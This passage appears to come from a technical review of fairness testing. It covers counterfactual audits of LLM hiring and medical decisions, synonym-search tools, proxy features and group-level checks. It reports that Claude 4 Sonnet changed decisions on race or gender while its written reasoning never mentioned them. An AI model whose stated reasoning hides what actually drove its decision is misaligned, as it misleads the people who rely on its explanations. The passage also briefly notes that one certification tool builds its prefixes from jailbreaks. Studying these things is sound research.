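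Extra runs also can't make up for having too few cases. Young and Matthews wrote six cases, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value in their test is 2/64, or 0.031. That can't be significant after correcting for seven comparisons, however many times each prompt is run.

### Screening résumés

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, modeled their audit on field experiments with real employers. They built 24,024 pairs of profiles for 6,006 real job postings. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, which suggested a Black applicant in one and a white applicant in the other. Each of 14 models had to say "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. For 13 of the models, Gao and colleagues also compared male and female names. In the table, positive gaps favor white or male applicants.

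| Model | White minus Black, percentage points | Male minus female, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, had a larger racial gap than the 1.6 points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among large US employers. No later model significantly favored white applicants, and nine favored Black ones. The largest reversal was 3.01 points, in Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how companies train models after the initial stage caused the reversal. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model from before 2024, so the evidence for a change between generations is weak.

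The average gap can also hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15.2%), but most of these changes cancelled out, as in the decision tree that Galhotra and colleagues tested. It's hard to say how many were due to race, because Gao and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, treated the answers as deterministic, and didn't measure how often they changed at random. Random changes should favor each group equally often, so they inflate the 15.2% but not the 3.01-point average gap.

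Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps by adding the same context to both résumés in a pair. With a simple prompt that told the model not to discriminate, the gaps were close to zero. They then added a company's name, location and description of its culture. With material from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black applicants for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white ones. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points, and the gaps consistently favored Black and female applicants.

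Removing the remarks about diversity from Meta's text left gaps of similar size, so the remarks probably don't explain the gaps. Asking the models to reason step by step before deciding made the gaps disappear, but they returned when Karvonen and Marks told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Adding the same context for both applicants is the text version of lowering both applicants' savings by 15. Interview rates alone can't show whether the added context moved applicants closer to the model's threshold or strengthened an existing preference. Comparing the probability of "yes" for each applicant in a pair, before and after adding the context, would help distinguish the two.

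A context can also hide a difference in how a model treats applicants, because a model that rejects every applicant passes any flip test. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everybody under the top 10% rule, so Karvonen and Marks used an older Claude model for that test.

Reading the models' explanations wouldn't have revealed the problem. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

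Gao and colleagues' prompts included the firm's name and location too, so those details can't fully explain Karvonen and Marks' larger gaps. The description of the company's culture, the instructions against discrimination and the real résumés may all have contributed. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), an early-stage study of freelancer profiles, reports that the model it tested gave very little weight to gender or ethnicity. A bank or employer should test the exact prompt it uses, with the job descriptions and selection rules its staff will add, rather than rely on any of these figures.

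### Medical decisions and open-ended advice

Young and Matthews found much less. Their larger study covered 17 models in 24 setups, using six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinician. Each case appeared with four races and two sexes, signalled by a label or a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after a correction across the whole study. Six remained significant after a weaker correction, applied within one model at a time, and all six favored Black patients.

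This result is stronger for pain ratings than for opioid offers. On the clinician's cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points out of 10, and the data ruled out anything much above 0.25. For offering an opioid, the data ruled out only differences above about 16 percentage points, and a difference close to that size would matter a great deal to patients. The choice of model mattered more than the patient's identity. The same white man received the high dose in 6% of responses from one model and 93% from another.

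A pass is meaningless if the prompt already contains the answer. In Young and Matthews's pilot study, the cases originally stated how patients rated their own pain. Two of the four models copied that number every time, so their answers couldn't vary with race. Young and Matthews removed the ratings before running the main tests.

These audits all asked for a number or a choice from a short list. Demir and colleagues argue that such tests miss differences in longer answers, which are what most people use language models for. They trained one version of a small model to predict the same next word for both members of a pair. It did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests but much worse on open-ended questions, where its two answers began alike and then diverged.

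To compare longer answers, they asked three language models to judge whether

- the advice was substantively the same
- it assumed the same level of ability
- the tone was the same
- it avoided irrelevant remarks about race or gender.

They used the median of the three judges' scores. The judges need testing too, because the separate model that scored answers during training gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white person or a man.

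That scoring model also affected what the trained model learned. Demir and colleagues began with a version trained on text that never mentioned people, which treated the groups alike but wasn't very helpful. Reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well, made it more helpful but widened the gaps between groups. Their best remedy swapped the demographic words in one answer and scored both answers under the same prompt, which slowed the growth of the gaps but didn't stop it. A developer whose model passes the test before reinforcement learning should therefore test it again afterwards.

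### Random prefixes and certificates

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) draws the added context at random, whereas Karvonen and Marks chose theirs by hand. It adds the same prefix to every prompt in a set that differs only in the demographic group, and a bias detector compares the responses. Repeating this with new prefixes gives an estimate, with high-confidence bounds, of how often the model responds without bias.

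For example, if 50 random prefixes all lead to unbiased responses, a tester can be 95% confident that the model responds without bias for at least 94% of such prefixes, because 0.94⁵⁰ is slightly below 0.05.

*Lumos* (2025), which presents a more general certification system, builds its prefixes from jailbreaks, instructions designed to get around a model's safety training. It mixes in further instructions in a random order and puts the same finished prefix before every prompt in the set.

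Unlike the solvers' proofs for small networks, a certificate based on sampling allows for some failures. It also covers only the prompts and the kind of prefix the tester chose. A certificate for random jailbreaks wouldn't show an employer how the model behaves with Meta's description of its culture, which contains no attempt to provoke the model. A condescending response will also count as unbiased if the detector misses its tone.

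## Same change or separate changes

Letting RIFair choose different synonyms for the two members of a pair helps it find many more failures but also changes what a failure means.

### What cancels and what doesn't

Write a linear score as

s = w·x + u·a,

where x lists the non-sensitive features, w lists their weights, and u is the weight on the sensitive feature a. One member of the pair has a = 1 and the other has a = 0, so their scores start u apart. If the tester adds the same change δ to both, the gap is

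[w·(x + δ) + u] − w·(x + δ) = u.

The change cancels. If the tester adds δ to the member with a = 1 and a different change δ′ to the other, the gap becomes

[w·(x + δ) + u] − w·(x + δ′) = u + w·(δ − δ′).

The second term has nothing to do with the sensitive feature, so the outcomes can differ even when u = 0.

For example, if we remove the weight on a from the small loan classifier, the score becomes s = 2·x1 + x2, with a threshold of 5. Two applicants with x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 1 both score 4.0. Raising x1 by 0.4 for the first and by 0.55 for the second gives them scores of 4.8 and 5.1. The classifier then refuses the first and approves the second, although it does not use a.

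Separate changes can also hide a real bias. With the weight of 0.4 restored, raising x1 by 0.5 for the applicant with a = 0 and by 0.3 for the applicant with a = 1 gives both a score of 5.0.

The number of failures depends on how far the search can move the features. Suppose it can move x1 and x2 by up to 0.25 each, which can raise or lower a score by up to 0.75. The table shows which pairs the search can make fail, grouped by the starting score of the applicant with a = 0.

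| Search | Weight of 0.4 on a | No weight on a |
|---|---|---|
| Plain flip test | 4.6 to 5 | None |
| Shared changes | 3.85 to 5.75 | None |
| Separate changes | 3.85 to 5.75 | 4.25 to 5.75 |

For the biased classifier, both searches break the same pairs, because a shared change can move the two scores gradually until the threshold lies between them. Separate changes add failures only in the classifier that ignores a. If all scores are equally common, that classifier appears to fail 79% as often as the biased one.

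This result holds only if the tester can make changes as small as they like, which isn't possible with words. Substituting the same synonym in both texts may move both across the threshold together. If a word has 15 possible substitutes, a tester can make 15 shared changes, or 225 combinations by changing each text separately, and some of those combinations may reveal a bias that none of the shared changes would.

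### The argument for separate changes

The KDD version of RIFair looks for the words that most influence the prediction, then chooses substitutes for each text separately. Li and colleagues argue that if two wordings mean the same thing, it shouldn't matter which applicant used which.

This is a reasonable requirement for a model, because a man and a woman with the same career won't describe it in the same words. If a bank refuses her because she wrote "nil" where he wrote "0", she has grounds for complaint whether or not her sex affected the decision.

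The formal standard in the KDD version also allows separate changes. It requires that, for every version v′ of a record and every permitted change δ,

D(y, f(v′ ⊕ δ)) ≤ ε.

Here y is the correct answer, f is the model, ⊕ applies the change, D measures how far the prediction is from the correct answer, and ε is the tolerance. Li and colleagues use this condition to prove that two versions with the same change receive predictions at most 2ε apart, since each prediction is within ε of the correct answer. The proof also works if the two versions have different changes.

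However, this standard makes the partner unnecessary. If a model answers yes to one text and no to the other, one of the answers is wrong, and that answer alone violates the standard. The violation doesn't show that race or sex influenced the model.

The argument also depends on the wordings being equivalent. It doesn't apply to the loan example, where incomes of 1.9 and 2.05 describe different finances and the difference is a reason to favor the higher one. Even with text, RIFair's entailment filter compares each new wording with the original, but not the new wordings with each other. The two can therefore differ more from each other than either does from the original, just as two incomes that each move by 0.25 can end up 0.5 apart.

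### The KDD comparison

Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of search on four text models. The table shows how often each search succeeded.

| Failure | Shared changes | Separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for the record, different for its partner | 7.9% | 18.0% |
| Wrong for the record, different for its partner | 6.5% | 19.5% |
| Wrong for both | 22.0% | 24.7% |

Separate changes more than doubled the first kind of failure and tripled the second, but increased the third by only about an eighth. A model that ignored race and sex could produce much the same increases. A search can get different answers from such a model only by changing the two texts differently, which shared changes don't allow. Shared changes can still produce the same wrong answer twice, because the same words will usually work for both texts.

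The 7.9% and 6.5% are better evidence that the sensitive feature matters. The texts in those pairs differ only in the sensitive words, so the models must have responded to those words. The additional 10 and 13 percentage points could come from the sensitive feature, the wording, or both.

One of the paper's examples shows the difficulty. Two texts describe a 28-year-old woman who works in protective services, one as Black and the other as Native American. The model correctly predicted an income of at most $50,000 for both. The search then replaced the capital gain of "0" with "nil" in the first text and "no capital gain manifestation" in the second, and used different terms for her sex. After these changes, the model predicted more than $50,000 for the Native American version only.

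In another example with the same woman, both texts contained "no capital gain manifestation", and the model predicted more than $50,000 for both. This suggests that the odd phrase, rather than her race, raised the prediction in the first example. But the search had changed other words too, so we can't be sure from these examples.

### Swapping the changes

A tester can investigate a pair like this with two more runs, by giving each applicant the other's wording. Suppose the model refused applicant 1 with wording 1 and approved applicant 2 with wording 2. The swapped texts have four possible results:

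| Applicant 1 with wording 2 | Applicant 2 with wording 1 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Approved | The pair is discriminatory with either wording |
| Refused | Refused | The pair is discriminatory with wording 2 |
| Approved | Approved | The pair is discriminatory with wording 1 |
| Approved | Refused | The outcome follows the wording, whoever the applicant is |

Only the last result rules out the sensitive feature as the cause of the different outcomes for these two wordings. In the loan example without a weight on a, swapping the raises of 0.4 and 0.55 also swaps the outcomes. With a weight of 0.4 on a, the applicant with a = 0 scores 4.8 after the smaller raise and 5.1 after the larger one, while the partner scores 5.2 and 5.5. The classifier refuses only the applicant with a = 0 after the smaller raise, so the pair is discriminatory at that income.

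If the model provides scores, the tester can also divide the gap into two parts:

f(x + δ, 1) − f(x + δ′, 0) = [f(x + δ, 1) − f(x + δ, 0)] + [f(x + δ, 0) − f(x + δ′, 0)].

The first bracket changes only the sensitive feature, and the second changes only the non-sensitive ones. In a linear model, the first bracket is always u. In other models, it depends on which member's change the tester uses. With the loan score 2·x1 + x2 + 0.4·a·x1, the same two raises produce a gap of 1.12. The sensitive feature contributes 0.82 to that gap at the higher income and 0.76 at the lower one, so the tester should report both.

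### The same-person control

Swapping explains individual failures. To find out how much of an overall failure rate comes from wording, a tester can run the same search on pairs in which the sensitive feature doesn't vary:

1. Make two identical copies of one applicant's text.
2. Search for separate changes that make the model answer yes to one copy and no to the other, with the same substitutes, limits and number of attempts as for the matched pair.
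3. Do the same with two copies of the partner's text.
4. Compare the copies' failure rates with the matched pair's.

If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, any difference between its answers to two separately reworded copies of a text must come from the wording. If its answers differ no more often for the matched pairs than for these copies, the separate changes provide no evidence about the effect of race or sex.

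In the loan example, two copies of the applicant with a = 0 can fail if the starting score is between 4.25 and 5.75, a range of 1.5 points. With a weight of 0.4 on a, matched pairs fail over a range of 1.9 points. The difference of 0.4 equals the range over which the plain flip test fails. So in this simple case, the tester does a great deal of searching and learns nothing that the flip test wouldn't have shown. In a neural network, the difference could be more informative, because the search may reach texts where the sensitive feature has a larger effect.

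The control doesn't work if rewording can change the answer for nearly every text. The copies will then fail almost every time, so the test can't detect an excess of failures above that rate. The tester would have to allow fewer or smaller changes.

The two sets of copies may also fail at different rates. Suppose rewording changes the model's answers for 20% of the men's texts and 35% of the women's. The model's decisions about women are then less stable, which is a form of unequal treatment even if men and women receive the same decisions on average. Nanda and colleagues, cited by Li and colleagues, found that some groups can be more vulnerable to perturbations than others and called this robustness bias.

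The KDD comparison doesn't include a same-person control, and no published study seems to have run one with an adversarial search. The same paper does have indirect evidence from searches that reworded a single text, with no partner. These changed the model's answer in about 29% of cases. A search given two copies of a text could reword only one and get different answers about as often. Since 29% is more than either 18.0% or 19.5%, sensitivity to wording could account for the whole increase. The comparison is rough because the searches had different aims.

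### Paraphrases as a baseline

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran a test similar to the same-person control, but with ordinary paraphrases instead of an adversarial search. They gave 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient, to the language model DeepSeek-R1. Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence while keeping the gender the same changed it in 14.1%.

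This also matters for shared changes, because even when two texts differ only in "male" and "female", the edit changes the wording as well as the patient's gender, and a model may respond to almost any edit. Under the rule Galhotra and colleagues proposed, answers that changed with gender still count as failures wherever gender is irrelevant to the diagnosis. But the failure rate alone doesn't show that the model is more sensitive to gender than to other edits.

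Yang and colleagues then repeated part of an earlier study of medical advice, which had found that models responded to patients' gender and writing style. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patients, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. The edits swapped the gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added colorful language. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests showed a larger effect than paraphrasing did, and all five involved colorful language and the smaller model.

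The paraphrases had to change about as much text as the edits they were compared with. For two of the three questions, paraphrases that altered 5% of the text changed 5% or 6% of the answers, and those that altered 60% changed 13% or 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a thorough paraphrase would therefore make the swap look harmless.

Running the same prompt repeatedly, as Young and Matthews did to measure their noise floor, isn't a substitute for comparing the edit with paraphrasing. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit had a larger effect than random variation between runs, but in 12 of those 14, the effect was no longer significant when Yang and colleagues compared it with paraphrasing.

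Some effects remain after comparison with the baseline. In 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, changing the person's gender to female lowered one model's log-odds of answering "professor" by about 0.5, which reduces the odds by about 40%. Swapping genders changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, because most of the model's answers were far from the threshold. The effect was clear because it consistently went in one direction, which a count of changed answers can't show. For example, two edits could each change 14% of answers even if only one of them always worked against women.

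Gender may still affect a result that paraphrasing could explain. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their medical datasets were small and that some paraphrases may have altered the meaning, which would make a real effect of gender harder to detect. Their baseline would also be too low for judging RIFair, because it comes from ordinary paraphrases, whereas an adversarial search chooses the most damaging wording it can find.

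### Letting one linked feature differ

Du and Chen's tool, CausalFT, relaxes the restriction for one feature during the search but restores it before counting failures. It works on tabular data and can be added to existing search tools such as ADF.

CausalFT first uses the training data to estimate which non-sensitive features the sensitive feature directly influences, then selects the one with the largest estimated effect. For race in a law school dataset, it selected the score on the LSAT, the admission test, which had an estimated effect of 4.75, compared with 2.29 for the next feature. The two members of a pair can then differ in both race and LSAT score. The search changes only the other features, and it makes the same changes in both records.

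In the algebra, all the entries of δ − δ′ are now zero except one, and the gap is

u + wc·(c − c′),

where c and c′ are the two members' LSAT scores and wc is the weight on that score. A difference in outcome could therefore come from race or from the LSAT, so CausalFT doesn't accept the pair as it stands. It looks in the test data for a record that differs from one of the members only in the sensitive feature and receives a different outcome. If it finds one, it counts the new pair. Otherwise, it discards the record.

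In an example from the Adult data, the search produced a separated man and a married woman who received different predictions. Either sex or marital status could have caused the difference. CausalFT then found a married man in the data who matched the woman in everything except sex, and the model's predictions for these two people also differed.

Du and Chen report that about 24% of the pairs needed this repair, although the counts in their table suggest about 18%. CausalFT repaired about 81% of them.

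They give two main reasons for relaxing the restriction. First, a sensitive feature often acts together with another feature. In their network for the Adult data, for instance, the effect of age depended strongly on marital status but much less on education. Ordinary search tools treat all non-sensitive features as equally important, so they spend much of their effort on features that hardly interact with the sensitive one. Second, fixing the two linked features at varied combinations of values leaves the tool with a smaller space to search.

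CausalFT gave better results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons across eight datasets, four models and six search tools. In the example Du and Chen highlight, the number of discriminatory records among 10,000 generated records rose from 3,020 to 3,440. Choosing the linked feature by its estimated causal effect worked better than choosing it by correlation in 831 comparisons, and about equally well in 432.

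Each comparison used the same model with and without CausalFT, so only the search changed. A higher share of discriminatory records among those generated therefore mainly means that the search concentrated better on places where the model fails, not that the model discriminates more.

Also, two thirds of the comparisons measured gaps between the average predictions for different groups of generated records, instead of counting discriminatory records. If the groups differ in a linked feature such as relationship or LSAT score, part of the gap may come from that feature. With one search tool on the Adult data, CausalFT increased the gap in favorable predictions between men and women from 0.082 to 0.116, a rise of 41%, while the share of discriminatory records rose only from 24.1% to 26.2%.

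For sex in the Adult data, with a six-layer network, CausalFT increased the average number of pairs from 2,812 to 4,590, including some that still needed repair, but the average share of discriminatory records rose only from 29.2% to 30.0%. Counting pairs makes the improvement look much larger because one record can belong to several pairs.

Finding more failing records can still help a developer fix a model. Du and Chen corrected the labels of the failing records and retrained their models on the corrected records. For the six-layer network, the share of discriminatory records fell by up to 29 percentage points, while accuracy fell by at most 5.8 points. They retested the models with CausalFT, though, so a different search might find failures that the retraining didn't remove.

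### Which to use

To attribute a difference in output to the sensitive feature, a tester should make the same changes to both members of a pair. For example, a regulator who asks whether a bank treats women worse than men needs pairs that differ only in sex. If the applications are text, the tester should also compare the results with those for paraphrases of similar length, to see whether swapping the sensitive words affects the output more than other small edits do.

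Separate changes are the right choice for testing whether a model treats equivalent inputs equally. For example, an employer that reads free-text applications might want to know whether two equally qualified people could receive different decisions because they phrased their experience differently. The tester has to make sure the two versions are equivalent, and should report the same-person failure rate beside the rate for matched pairs. An adversarial search doesn't account for who tends to use each wording, so it can't show whether the model penalizes a style more common in one group.

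A tester with time for both can search with separate changes, then swap the changes between the two members of each pair that fails. The pair counts as discriminatory only if its members still receive different outcomes when their non-sensitive features are the same.

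## Testing a model that never sees the sensitive feature

If a model doesn't take the sensitive feature as an input, no discriminatory pair exists, however unequal the model's decisions are.

### Why every pair passes

A model that never sees the sensitive feature can be written as f(x), where x lists the non-sensitive features. The members of a matched pair are (x, a) and (x, a′), where a and a′ are different values of the sensitive feature. A shared perturbation δ changes them to (x + δ, a) and (x + δ, a′), but the model's input is only x + δ, so it returns f(x + δ) for both. This is true for every starting record and every δ, so even a better search can't find a pair that the model treats differently. If the model's output is partly random, both members have the same probability of each output, and their outputs differ only by chance.

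The reverse also holds. Suppose a model f(x, a) takes the sensitive feature a as an input but passes the flip test on every possible record. For each x, its outcome is the same whatever the value of a, so a model that uses only x could make the same decisions. Passing the flip test therefore shows, at best, that the model behaves as if its developers had deleted the sensitive column. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, which Wang and colleagues consider generally insufficient.

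The proof covers only the part of the system that the tester runs. Suppose a bank's software uses the sex on an application form to look up a risk category, and passes only the category to the model. A flip test on the model alone will show no difference, but changing the sex on the form may change the decision. Testers should change the sensitive feature at the earliest point in the system they can reach.

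### Equal finances, unequal approvals

Take the small loan classifier again, but replace the sensitive feature with a proxy p:

s = 2·x1 + x2 + 0.4·p.

The classifier approves applicants who score at least 5. The proxy might record whether the applicant lives in a certain district. It is 1 for 90% of group A and 10% of group B, and 0 for everyone else.

No discriminatory pair exists, because the formula doesn't contain the group. But among people with equal incomes and savings, p adds an average of 0.36 to the scores of group A and 0.04 to those of group B, a difference of 0.32. The table shows the effect on approvals when savings are 1 and p is unrelated to income.

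| Income | Score if p = 0 | Score if p = 1 | Approved in group A | Approved in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.9 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 90% | 10% |
| 2.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 100% | 100% |

The average scores differ by 0.32 at every income, but the approval rates differ only near the threshold, where the gap is 80 percentage points. A classifier that added 0.4 directly for group A would have a gap of 100 points there, so deleting the group column and letting the classifier use p would remove only a fifth of the gap.

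Changing p alone would reveal its effect, but only to a tester who already suspects p.

Measuring how much the model uses the sensitive feature doesn't help either. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, gives an example in which the sensitive feature is the square of another feature, x1, and the model uses only x1. The sensitive feature's Shapley value, a common measure of how much a feature contributes to a prediction, is zero, but the model's output still depends statistically on that feature.

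### Counterfactual flips

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for models that don't take the sensitive feature as an input. The tester trains a second classifier, g, to predict the sensitive feature from the non-sensitive ones.

1. Take a record x that the model refuses.
2. Change its non-sensitive features until the model approves it. Repeat this to collect k different approved versions, c1 to ck.
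3. Use g to predict the group of the original record and of each approved version.
4. Calculate the share of approved versions for which the predicted group has changed:

CFlips(x) = (1/k) · Σ 1[g(ci) ≠ g(x)].

The bracket equals 1 if the predictions differ and 0 if they agree. Cornacchia and colleagues call the approved versions counterfactuals but don't use a causal model. They include only people for whom g predicts the correct group, average the result within each group, and take the difference between the two averages, which is ideally zero.

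In the loan example, an applicant with an income of 1.5, savings of 1 and p = 0 scores 4.0. Raising the income to 2 leads to approval, and so does raising it to 1.8 while also changing p to 1. If the groups differ only in p, the group that g predicts will change in the second case but not the first. For an applicant with p = 1, changing p to 0 makes approval harder, so a search will rarely make that change. Flips will therefore be more common in group B, where most people have p = 0.

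In *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) tested ten models, three of them trained with methods meant to reduce unfairness. None of the ten took the sensitive feature as an input when making predictions. The datasets covered income (Adult), crime and German credit. For each refused record, the researchers used software to generate 100 approved versions. The table shows their results for five of the models on the Adult data. The last column compares how often each model correctly predicted a high income for men and women who had one.

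| Model | Men's versions that looked female | Women's versions that looked male | Gap in correct high-income predictions, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10% | 77% | 5.5 |
| Random forest | 8% | 81% | 2.2 |
| Fair risk minimization | 25% | 57% | 1.9 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 35% | 43% | 14.0 |
| Fair classification | 57% | 27% | 24.5 |

For the seven ordinary models, between 74% and 81% of women's approved versions looked male, while at most about 10% of men's looked female. The fairness methods narrowed this difference, and one reversed it. But the two models with the smallest differences in flips had the largest gaps in correct predictions, so a developer who chose a model by flips alone could widen that gap.

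### What a flip shows

Cornacchia and colleagues describe a change of apparent group as a possible warning sign of discrimination, but they sometimes treat it as proof of bias. It is safer to treat it only as a possible warning sign, because qualifications can also reveal a person's group.

Suppose the bank uses only income and savings, and most people with incomes above 1.8 belong to group A. A refused applicant from group B with an income of 1.5 and savings of 1 needs an income of 2 for approval. The second classifier will then place the approved version of this applicant in group A, although the bank only required enough money.

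Something similar must happen in the Adult data, where about 85% of the people who earned more than $50,000 were men. An accurate income model will approve records that resemble those of high earners, and many of those records will look male. To judge how many flips are due to qualifications, a tester could run the same procedure on a simple model that uses only features reviewers have accepted as qualifications.

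The method can help identify which features shift the predicted gender. For each approved version, Cornacchia and colleagues recorded how much each feature and the predicted probability of being male had changed, then calculated the correlation between the two changes. They used a version of the Adult data without the sensitive features or any features strongly correlated with them. Longer weekly hours were associated with a higher predicted probability of being male, and clerical work with a lower one.

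The flip rate also doesn't account for how far an approved version is from the original. A second measure gives more weight to closer versions by dividing the credit for each unflipped version by log2(rank + 1), so the closest version has a weight of 1 and the third closest a weight of 0.5. A score of 1 means no flips. For logistic regression on the Adult data, the score was 0.89 for men and 0.25 for women, which is the same pattern as the flip rate showed.

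### How the result depends on the tester's choices

For fair risk minimization, the gap in flips rose from 0.3 percentage points with ten approved versions of each record to 32.5 points with 100. For most other models, the gap stabilized after about 20 versions.

The gap also depends on where the approved versions come from. The figures in the table use newly generated records. When Cornacchia and colleagues instead drew the approved versions from real people in the dataset, the gap for adversarial debiasing rose from 8 to 54 points.

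The second classifier can matter even more. On the full Adult data, three types of second classifier predicted sex well, with AUCs of about 0.94, and gave similar results for most models. On the stripped data, their AUCs were about 0.8. The table shows the gap in flips that each one gave for the same logistic regression, using approved versions from the dataset. (The shares labelled male follow from the published precision and recall.)

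| Second classifier | AUC | Share of people it labelled male | Gap in flips, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.80 | 78% | 84 |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 75% | 73 |
| XGBoost | 0.79 | 67% | 8 |

A tester could not have chosen between these classifiers by their AUCs alone, yet the choice determined whether the test found severe bias or very little. This may be partly because men made up 68% of the data and the random forest labelled too many people male. That makes a change from female to male more likely and the reverse less likely. The random forest also recognized only about 45% of the women, and the test excludes the rest.

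On the German credit data, the neural network labelled everyone male. That left no women to test, so the published gap was zero for all ten models, which looks like perfect fairness. A tester should therefore report how many people from each group were included in the calculation, how often the second classifier was right about each group, and the results from more than one second classifier.

Mougan Navarro proposes a test that doesn't need approved versions. A second classifier tries to predict a person's group from how much each feature contributed to the model's output, and if it succeeds, that suggests unequal treatment. In the loan example, it would predict the group from p's contribution with an AUC of 0.90. Reducing the weight on p from 0.4 to 0.0004 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though p would then affect almost nobody. The test can also flag a legitimate qualification whose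 values differ between the groups.

### A hiring audit that corrected every flagged decision

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) measured how much inequality remains after a model's direct use of sensitive features is undone. Barach trained a logistic regression on the Adult data to stand in for hiring software, treating an income above $50,000 as a decision to advance the candidate. This model did take sensitive features as inputs, namely sex, race, and whether the person was 40 or over. Its other inputs were education, weekly hours and type of employer.

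The audit sets the three sensitive features to the same baseline values for everyone, runs the model again, and flags each decision that changes. Each flag therefore identifies a discriminatory pair in which one member has the baseline values.

Barach then replaced every flagged decision with the decision for the baseline record. The corrected decisions depend only on education, hours and type of employer, so they would pass every flip test. The table gives the disadvantaged group's rate of favorable decisions divided by the other group's rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of adverse impact.

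| Data and sensitive feature | Before correction | After correction | Ratio in the recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.078 | 0.449 | 0.36 |
| Adult, race | 0.386 | 0.582 | 0.60 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.645 | 0.703 | 0.78 |

COMPAS is a dataset about reoffending, where the favorable outcome is a low-risk rating. All three ratios improved, but none reached 0.80. Women still advanced less than half as often as men after the correction.

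Barach attributes the remaining gap to features such as education and hours worked, which the audit counts as merit but which correlate with the sensitive features. If women in the data work fewer paid hours than men, a model that favors long hours will advance fewer women, even if sex is not one of its inputs.

Failing the guideline doesn't prove proxy discrimination, because a model that predicted every outcome correctly would also fail it in all three cases. The last column shows the ratios for such a model, calculated from Barach's figures for each group. For sex, it would do worse than the corrected model. The gap may still be unfair, since discrimination may have affected the incomes themselves.

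To find out whether hours are a qualification or a proxy for sex, an employer would have to check whether they predict job performance, both overall and among men and women separately. If hours help predict performance only by distinguishing men from women, they are a proxy.

The correction also withdrew more than half of the model's original advances on Adult, which the ratios don't show. Barach flagged 8.0% of the decisions, but only 0.9% of all decisions were rejections that became advances, so the other 7.1% must have been advances that became rejections. The model originally advanced 12.8% of candidates, and the correction lowered that rate to about 6.6%.

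The choice of baseline probably contributed to this. Resetting the sensitive features to the baseline lowered men's scores by an average of 7.5 points, which could not happen in a logistic regression if the baseline had the most favorable value of each feature. Barach classed people aged 40 or over as disadvantaged, but in income data they may well have higher scores than younger people. An auditor should report changes in both directions, because a ratio can improve without many people in the disadvantaged group gaining anything.

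If an employer deleted the sensitive columns and retrained the model, the gap might widen again, because retraining could change the weights on education and hours. Barach's correction leaves those weights unchanged.

### Group checks to run alongside a paired test

A paired test should come with comparisons of the model's decisions across real groups. Mougan Navarro defines three suitable comparisons.

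| Check | What the tester compares between groups | What the tester needs besides group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval rates | Nothing more |
| Conditional demographic parity | Approval rates among people with similar qualifications | A decision about which features are qualifications |
| Equal opportunity | Approval rates among people who deserve approval | Knowledge of who deserves it |

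Demographic parity is the easiest to check, but it mixes the effects of proxies with real differences in income or experience. In the loan example, it could also miss most of the problem if few applicants were near the threshold. Comparing people with an income of 1.9 and savings of 1 would show the full gap of 80 points.

That comparison works because it lets p vary. If the tester also required applicants to have the same p, the gap would disappear for the same reason that every matched pair passes. The tester therefore has to decide which features count as qualifications and publish that list with the result.

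Equal opportunity addresses qualifications more directly, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Mougan Navarro mentions that a bank could grant loans to a random sample of applicants, which would provide that information but cost the bank some money and might also harm the borrowers who default.

Equal rates can also hide unequal treatment, as they did in the decision tree that Galhotra and colleagues tested. In *FlipTest*, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) look for this by matching each woman in the data with a different man so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible. For large datasets, they approximate the matching with a neural network. They then list the women the model hires while rejecting their partners, and the women it rejects while hiring their partners.

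If there are equal numbers of men and women, the difference in length between the two lists equals the difference in the number of hires, so a model can satisfy demographic parity even if both lists are long. In one artificial example, the hiring model read only hair length and work experience. The women on the first list tended to have much longer hair than those on the second, and the women on the second list had much less experience than their partners. Black and colleagues treat such patterns as a reason to investigate, since a difference in experience may justify the decision. The matching, like situation testing, depends on a measure of distance between people.

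All of these checks require knowing who belongs to which group. Estimated membership is a risky substitute, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) recommends treating audits based on estimated race only as diagnostic tools. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) report in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that adjusting predictions according to an estimated group generally fails to make them fair to the real groups.

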